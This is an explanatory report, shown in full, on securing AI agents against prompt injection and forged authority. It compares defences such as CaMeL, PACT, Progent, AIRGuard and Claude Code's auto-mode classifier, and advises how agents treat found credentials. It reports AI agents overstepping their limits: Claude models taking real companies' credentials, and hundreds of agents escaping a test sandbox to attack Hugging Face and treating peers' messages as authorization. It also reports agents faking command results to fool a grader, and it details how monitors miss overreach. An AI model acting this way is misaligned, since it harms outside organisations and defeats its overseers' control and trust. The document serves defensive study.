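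The argument for outside software is that whoever wrote the invoice has had a chance to influence the model, so the model is a poor judge of whether to pay. Training may make the model resist almost every time, but an attacker can keep trying, and nobody can prove in advance that the model will refuse. A fixed rule gives the same answer however persuasive the invoice is. Dantuluri and Sundi go further and assume that the attacker controls everything the model outputs. A design that is safe on that assumption stays safe when the company changes models or an attacker finds a new way to manipulate them.

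The argument for letting the model judge is that a payment can be a mistake without breaking any rule. For example, the supplier may be genuine, the account the usual one, the amount under the limit and the token valid, but the invoice is for a delivery that the manager cancelled last week. Software that applies fixed rules will miss this unless someone thought to write a rule for it. A model that has read the correspondence may understand what the payment is for and notice that it makes no sense.

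### One injected payment in CaMeL

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating privileged planning from the quarantined processing of tool outputs. The plan comes only from the user's request.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived today. A fraudster sent the invoice, which lists account 7731 and contains a hidden instruction for the agent to email the salary file to an outside address. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows.

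1. A planning model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It sets out the steps: open today's invoice, take the amount and account number from it, and pay.
2. The software opens the invoice and gives it to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The second model reads the hidden line but can only hand back an amount and an account number. The plan has no step for sending email, so the salary file stays where it is.
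4. The second model returns $4,800 and account 7731. The software keeps a record that both came from an email.
5. Before paying, the software applies its policy. If the policy says that untrusted email must not determine a payment, the software refuses.

The hidden line fails at the third step however it is worded. The false account number reaches the fifth step, where only the policy can stop it. A company that accepts account numbers by email, because its real suppliers send them that way, would pay the fraudster. The strict policy would prevent that payment, but the company would also refuse its real suppliers' invoices.

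Fan and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, using 97 harmless tasks and 27 attacks. CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models they tried, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate fell from 59.8% without a defence to 30.9%. On the other four models, it fell by 9 to 31 percentage points. Fan and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so CaMeL might do better in a test run by its designers.

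### PACT checks each part of an action

Fan and colleagues blame these losses on judging each action as a whole. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss wants the page to determine the email's text but not its recipient. Their system, PACT, therefore separately checks each argument (a value that the agent fills in).

Every tool has a contract that gives each argument a role. In a payment, the account number is a "target", which determines where the agent's authority goes, and the reference text is "content". PACT also labels each value with its sources and a level of trust, in this order:

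trusted constant > user > tool output > external source

When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower level of trust:

τ(combined) = min(τ₁, τ₂)

Just before the tool runs, PACT checks that each value's trust is at least the minimum for its role. An account number from the fraudster's email has too little trust to be used as a target, so PACT blocks the payment, but it would accept an invoice number from the same email as reference text. The labels follow a value from step to step, so copying the account number into a spreadsheet and reading it back doesn't raise its trust. When Fan and colleagues switched off this tracking in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

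A genuine supplier's account number may also arrive by email, so a contract can name a trusted procedure that certifies a value for one role. For example, the finance agent's software could look up the number in the company's list of suppliers and pay only if it finds a match.

With GPT-4o-mini, PACT stopped every AgentDojo attack and the agent completed 46.4% of the harmless tasks, about 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL. For two of the other models, the paper reports a security score of 96.3% in its text but 100% in its table. Whichever figure is correct, the evidence on security is weak because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded against each model without any defence, and the gain in completed tasks is better supported.

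PACT made no errors in 17 test scenarios where the researchers supplied correct labels. When software assigned the labels on 20 real MCP tools, using a language model for the ambiguous cases, it got the role right 87.1% of the time and the source right 77.4%.

### Progent controls changes to the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a set of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow payments of up to $5,000 to account 2291. Writing rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more.

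This creates an opening for attackers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The current version of Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions lies entirely within another. If A(P) is the set of actions that the present rules allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

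A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. After reading the fake invoice, the model might propose a rule that allows payments to account 7731. The solver would identify this as an expansion, and the company could have the manager decide. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user with an approver that accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions. The first set of rules, which the model wrote before it had read anything hostile, was enough to cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

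Progent does not stop attacks that use only actions the task needs. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into preferring the seller's product over other valid options.

### AIRGuard asks who authorized the action

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowing where a value came from is not enough to justify acting on it. A reliable document may contain an email address that nobody has authorized the agent to write to. The paper calls the underlying mistake authority confusion, meaning that the agent treats text an attacker could influence as sufficient grounds for acting.

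For each proposed action, AIRGuard records the action, its target, its effect, and the document or message that prompted it. It compares this record with a grant of authority that specifies an issuer, a scope and a lifetime. A web page or a tool's output cannot be the issuer. AIRGuard then chooses among seven responses, including allowing the action, asking the user, running the action in isolation and blocking it. It also keeps a history so it can react when an agent reads a secret and later contacts an outside address.

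In one test, an agent had to package an add-on using a script that came with it, but the script also deleted safety instructions from a configuration file. One defence, MELON, let the script run because running it fitted the task. Another, AIRGuard, blocked the script because the agent had no authority to execute programs, so the agent could not package the add-on.

The table gives one or two results for each system. The tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

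| System and test | Successful attacks, without and with it | Harmless tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 30.9% |
| PACT, AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 46.4% |
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AIRGuard, DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |

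Qin and colleagues examined the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against two GPT models despite AIRGuard, a system built to enforce rules. In 11 of them, the failure was one of judgement, because AIRGuard had not recognised the decisive step as risky.

### What developers ask of their models

Fixed rules also work poorly for vague requests, which someone has to interpret. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent often has to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling side effects. If a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", a rule that permits deletion will let it delete the shared copies as well as the local ones, while a rule that forbids deletion will block it even if the developer wanted the branches deleted.

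*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to make such decisions. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. Claude should treat instructions inside an email, a document or a tool's output as information to consider, not as orders it has to obey. By default, Claude should assume it is not talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company.

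Claude should also be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with those that restrict it. Suppose the company that deploys Claude allows it to swear, and a user's message includes text, supposedly from that company, telling it not to swear. Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user had asked. If the text claimed to lift a restriction instead, Claude would give it only as much trust as it gives a user. A forged message from the manager could therefore easily stop the finance agent from making a payment, but should not be able to get it to make one.

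OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar result by ranking OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, though a higher-ranking instruction can give them some. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 but mention no change to this ranking.

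These rules also apply to approvals that one agent relays to another. Suppose the payment agent tells the finance agent that the manager has approved account 7731. Under Anthropic's rules, a subordinate agent's output is information, so the finance agent should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. Under OpenAI's rules, the report has no authority if it arrives as a tool's output, unless the developer has said to rely on it.

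An approval is harder to handle when an agent passes it to other agents it directs. Askell and colleagues say that the directing agent acts as their user or as the company deploying them. If a fake invoice leads the finance agent to believe that the manager approved the account, the payment agent receives that claim of approval from an agent it is supposed to obey.

The model also depends on other software to identify who is speaking. Under the Model Spec, the application sets each message's role, and a developer may also use the user role for other data. If the company's software pastes an email into a user message as plain text, the model may have no reliable way to distinguish the fraudster's words from the manager's.

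### Do models accept forged authority?

The tests of AIRGuard give some idea of how well models make this distinction alone. They used AgentTrap, a set of 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-ons and helper files. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini, 20.9% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.7% against GPT-5.3-codex. Many of the attacks do not involve a forged approval, so these rates measure a broader weakness. Hu's results on unverified authorizations also suggest that models struggle to tell the difference on their own.

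Qin and colleagues also tested putting AIRGuard's policy into GPT-5.4-mini's instructions without enforcing it. Successful attacks fell from 22% to 17%, and the model completed no fewer harmless tasks. Since there were 100 malicious tasks, this is a difference of five attacks and could be partly luck. Enforcing the policy reduced the rate to 4%.

Newer models can resist injected instructions much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. An attacker who tuned them against the model in use would probably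 succeed more often.

This is good evidence that a model's own judgement can be useful. But the same attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against one developer's model as against another's, so a company might not want to rely on that judgement alone.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and the constant prompts led to approval fatigue. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model, called the classifier.

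1. Software allows some actions without consulting the classifier, such as reading files and editing those in the project folder.
2. For anything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

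The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, because they can contain injected instructions. A separate program scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

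| Test | First answer only | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted that got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that goes too far while trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, even though nobody had forged anything. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether it covers the action.

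Anthropic also found that when one agent passes a task to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if they came from the user, so any task looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, but then it only adds a warning.

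In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. By then users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own company's data may be more careful, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is large.

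Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people do consider some requests carefully. A manager may therefore be more useful reviewing a plan to pay a new supplier than approving each of its 50 steps.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier with invented cases, and then strengthened it. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of the 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries roughly a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. Under the cost rule for checks, a checker with the 17% and 0.4% error rates would reduce the average cost of the flagged $4,800 payment from $21.50 to about $4.50, though Anthropic measured those rates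 on coding work.

### Where the two positions meet

The systems that enforce rules rely on models and people. A language model writes Progent's rules and decides some of PACT's labels, and people must approve exceptions. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that PACT cannot stop harmful text in a field that may hold outside content, or a dangerous action that uses only trusted values.

The developers who favour judgement also accept that it has limits. Askell and colleagues say that firm rules make most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to a payment to a stranger. Auto mode has fixed lists of what to allow, and Anthropic has added a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. Anthropic still advises people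 to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* argues that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Restricting the action therefore helps even when the model has been fooled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise points companies that deploy agents to established controls such as isolation and minimal access.

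It is harder to decide what the judge should read. Auto mode's classifier never receives the text of an invoice, so the invoice can't mislead it directly. But if the manager has said to pay today's invoices, a payment to account 7731 looks like what the manager asked for. The classifier can't tell whether the account number came from the supplier or a fraudster, and Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection. The classifier also wouldn't detect the cancelled delivery unless the manager had mentioned it in the same session. A model that read the invoice and the correspondence might detect both problems, but the fraudster could then use those documents to mislead it.

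The company can reduce this risk by letting the model's verdict, like any other context, narrow what the token allows but not widen it. The model that reads the invoice could hold a payment for the manager to review, but could not approve one that the rules forbid. Similarly, AIRGuard's own risk estimates can make its response stricter but cannot permit an action outside the grant.

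## What should an agent do with a token it finds or suspects?

If the finance agent finds a credential that nobody gave it, such as the administrator's bank key in the old configuration file, it should leave the credential alone and tell someone where it is.

### Why access is not permission

A token records its issuer's decision to let a particular holder do particular things. The bank issued this key to an administrator for running the account. The finance agent is not the administrator, and the key may not have been meant for paying suppliers, so nobody with the authority to let the agent use it has done so. The finance manager's instruction to pay invoices doesn't change this, because the manager cannot pass on powers that belong to the administrator.

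There are also practical reasons, since a company limits its agent by limiting the agent's token. If the agent may use any key it finds, a $5,000 limit on its own token does little to restrict its payments, and the company's exposure depends on which keys people have left in folders. The bank's records would also name the administrator as the payer. If a thief had found the same key, investigators would have to separate the agent's payments from the thief's.

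*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) formally defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the user's request authorizes, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads a place that the researchers have listed as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys. By this test, the finance agent did nothing wrong in coming across the key while it searched the invoice folder. Searching the administrator's private files for a key would be overeager even if the agent never used one. Most of the difficulty in applying the test is deciding what a request implicitly authorizes.

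### A shared key, an implied permission and an emergency

A developer might ask an agent to run the tests in the developer's own project, where a settings file holds a key to a test database. The tests use that key every time they run, so the developer presumably expects the agent to use it. The same file may also hold a key to the live customer database. If a test fails for lack of realistic data, the agent should not switch to that key, because a request to run tests doesn't suggest that anyone wanted the agent to access customer records. If a whole team shares a key, the developer may be entitled to use it but not to let an agent use it, so the agent should ask first.

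Some tasks imply access without mentioning it. A request to publish a website implies permission to use the publishing token set up for that site, but not a colleague's token if that one has expired. Papirus's video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, about the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model), describes a similar case from Anthropic's testing. A user asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It found another person's access token on the system and used it without asking. The request implied the use of some GitHub credential, most naturally the user's own.

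The best case for using a found key is an emergency. Suppose the agent sees large sums leaving the company's bank account, and the administrator's key could freeze the account. A freeze is easy to undo, and the administrator would probably be grateful. But the agent may have mistaken the month-end payments for theft. An attacker who knows that agents break rules in emergencies can also stage one and leave a key where the agent will find it. The company can prepare by giving the agent a token that can only freeze payments and the phone number of someone who answers at night. Without these, the agent can still stop its own payments and raise the alarm. In a few real emergencies, this will lose money that using the found key would have saved.

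### Claude models and real companies' credentials

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models therefore had permission to take credentials, but only within the exercise. Their instructions set no limits on where they could look and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which SecurityWeek describes.

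| Model | What it did with credentials | What it concluded about the target | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a company's application and infrastructure credentials | Real, but part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took a security company's credentials and used them to reach its database | Simulated | No |
| Internal research model | Read credentials belonging to a company | Simulated at first, later real | Yes, when it concluded that the target was real |
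| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Used a stored password to become an administrator, then collected more credentials | Part of the exercise | It had tried to abandon the task earlier, but a flaw in the test prevented it |

Opus 4.7 reasoned much like a finance agent that uses a key because the bank accepts it. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was a permitted target because the test machine could reach it and it had the same name as the fictional company.

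Anthropic first reported that the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it corrected this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

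The researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. When they added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A clear statement of what was off limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but this is less certain for Mythos 5. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

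### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI had disclosed a larger incident nine days before Anthropic's report. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet on 10 July, confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the platform, and posted the credentials on a message board that the agents had improvised. Over the next three days, agents used some of these credentials and went on to take Hugging Face's own credentials for cloud services, code and staff messaging. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services.

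Few of these agents seem to have thought they had permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway.

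A few agents refused to take part. One agent found a key that could delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to delete them, but kept using other credentials it had no right to use. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in. Most of the attackers stopped only when their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, probably because something outside had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

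None of the agents told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered telling one. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they had not looked for one. Another agent noticed a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the warning on the message board, where most readers were taking part in the attack.

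### How often do agents misuse credentials?

These incidents are not enough to estimate how often the same thing happens in ordinary work. Anthropic's first three occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, but few of the other runs may have included a real company's credentials. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other incidents as severe as the four.

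Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. These figures cover more than credential misuse. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real system.

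Agents have also taken credentials in less extreme settings. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card notes an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer. Papirus describes another case, in which the model had no tool for searching an internal knowledge base, so it used a Slack token it found on the machine to message a bot. A later system card, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, reports that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials and several times obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

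In a test by the security company Aikido, an agent running on Opus 4.6 exploited missing permission checks in a gym's booking system in nine of ten attempts, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. This agent too treated what the system let it do as permission, though it didn't need a stolen key. Aikido tested only one made-up application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and expected more refusals with it on.

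The software and instructions around a model also strongly affect its behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a repeat of the test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. A stripped-down test may therefore greatly overstate how often a company's own agent would misuse a key.

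A company can also keep an agent from reaching credentials it doesn't need. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists six common weaknesses in how companies set up coding agents, including access to credentials that are broader or last longer than the task requires. A software update rarely fixes this, because the company has to change what the agent can reach.

### A signed order and an exposed key

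Agents can also go wrong by trusting forged authority. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) treats forged approvals and the use of out-of-scope credentials as separate risks, but the finance agent could face both at once. Suppose it receives an order to pay $4,800 to account 7731, which the company has never paid. The finance manager's signature on the order is valid. The agent then finds a copy of the manager's private signing key in a shared folder. Anyone with access to the folder could have signed the order, so the agent should do the following.

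1. Hold the payment. A delay may cost a late fee, but the company might never recover money sent to a thief.
2. Leave the key alone, without signing a test message to see whether it works.
3. Ask the manager, through a channel that the sender of the order does not control, whether the manager ordered this payment to this account.
4. Report the exposed key to the manager and to whoever is responsible for the company's keys.
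5. Let that person revoke the key and issue a new one.
6. Keep the order and a record of what the agent read and did, and leave the file where it is until someone has examined it.
7. Carry on with work that does not depend on the key, such as reading new invoices. Other orders signed with the key have to wait.

The second step rules out even a quick test of whether the key is still dangerous, because testing a key means using it. The agent that checked the 14 Hugging Face credentials was already using strangers' accounts before it shared the credentials. A successful test also doesn't show that the agent has permission to use the key. A test could use up a single-use token, warn a thief who is watching, or leave a login that investigators mistake for the thief's. The issuer can usually look up the key's status without using it.

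The report should give the file's location and perhaps the key's last few characters. Pasting in the whole key will also put it in chat histories and logs. The company also has to tell the agent whom to contact. Otherwise, the agent may conclude, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack, that it cannot reach anyone.

Reporting can also help other victims. When OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

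The agent should not itself revoke the manager's key, because other payments and programs may depend on it and the agent may not know which. Whoever revokes it should also look for anything an intruder could use to make more credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator token, so cancelling the old tokens would not have kept them out.

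Deleting the exposed file could destroy evidence or the only working copy of a key. In one test in *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file in a folder it was asked to clean up, including the only copy of some production credentials. The company should also keep the agent's log where the agent cannot edit it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands, apparently while testing ways to fool the program that would grade them.

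### Confirming the payment out of band

Out-of-band confirmation works only if the requester does not control the channel. The finance agent could call the manager on a number from the staff directory or send a request to a separate approval app. It should not reply to the suspicious message or use a phone number from the invoice. The question should include the amount, the supplier and the account number, because a yes to a vague question could refer to a different order.

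During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization, although the second had no right to give it. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. An agent should seek permission from someone who has the right to give it, and should not treat silence as a yes.

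Some of the agents later began signing their messages after one had accidentally impersonated another. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but nothing connected that key to a person who could authorize anything. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

If the manager confirms the $4,800 payment, the agent should get a new order signed with the replacement key and have the old order cancelled, so the company does not pay twice. If the manager denies it, somebody has probably used the exposed key, and the company needs to check every recent order signed with it.

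If the manager does not answer, the agent should try a deputy. If nobody can check, it should refuse the payment, because an exposed signing key and a new account together probably put the chance of fraud above the 4% limit worked out earlier.

### Stopping too easily and doing too much

An agent that stops at every oddity is not much use either. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether seven models would send credentials to illegitimate destinations and whether they could still complete genuine tasks. Restrictive policies reduced leaks partly by making the agents less willing to act. Having the agents check where the credentials were going could improve both security and task completion. But even agents that avoided a phishing site rarely finished the task through a trusted one. A finance agent that refuses to pay through a link in a suspicious email should still check whether it can pay the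 bill using the supplier's details in the company's own records.

The agent's response should also be proportionate to the evidence. An unfamiliar account justifies asking about one payment, while an exposed signing key justifies holding every order signed with it. Treating both alike would add to the manager's approval fatigue.

An agent with good reason to stop needs a way to do so. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to give up and could not. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken, and to stay within their permissions even after finding exposed credentials.

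Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks companies that test its models to confirm that each task is solvable and to state what is out of scope. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real. For the same reason, a company should tell its finance agent to use only the credentials supplied for the task, instead of telling it that no others exist.

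The opposite mistake is to take drastic action alone. An agent convinced that someone has stolen the manager's key might lock the manager's account, empty the shared folder or write to the company's suppliers. If the agent is wrong, it has created an emergency. Even if it is right, it may have destroyed evidence or alerted the thief. OpenAI reports that some agents in the Hugging Face attack took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Those agents had no more authority over the systems than the attackers did, even though their aim was better.

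Where waiting for a person would take too long, the company can decide in advance how to respond. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to the agents' message board, and they advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Similarly, the finance agent's company could have software freeze all payments signed with a reported key, and name a person who can lift the freeze.
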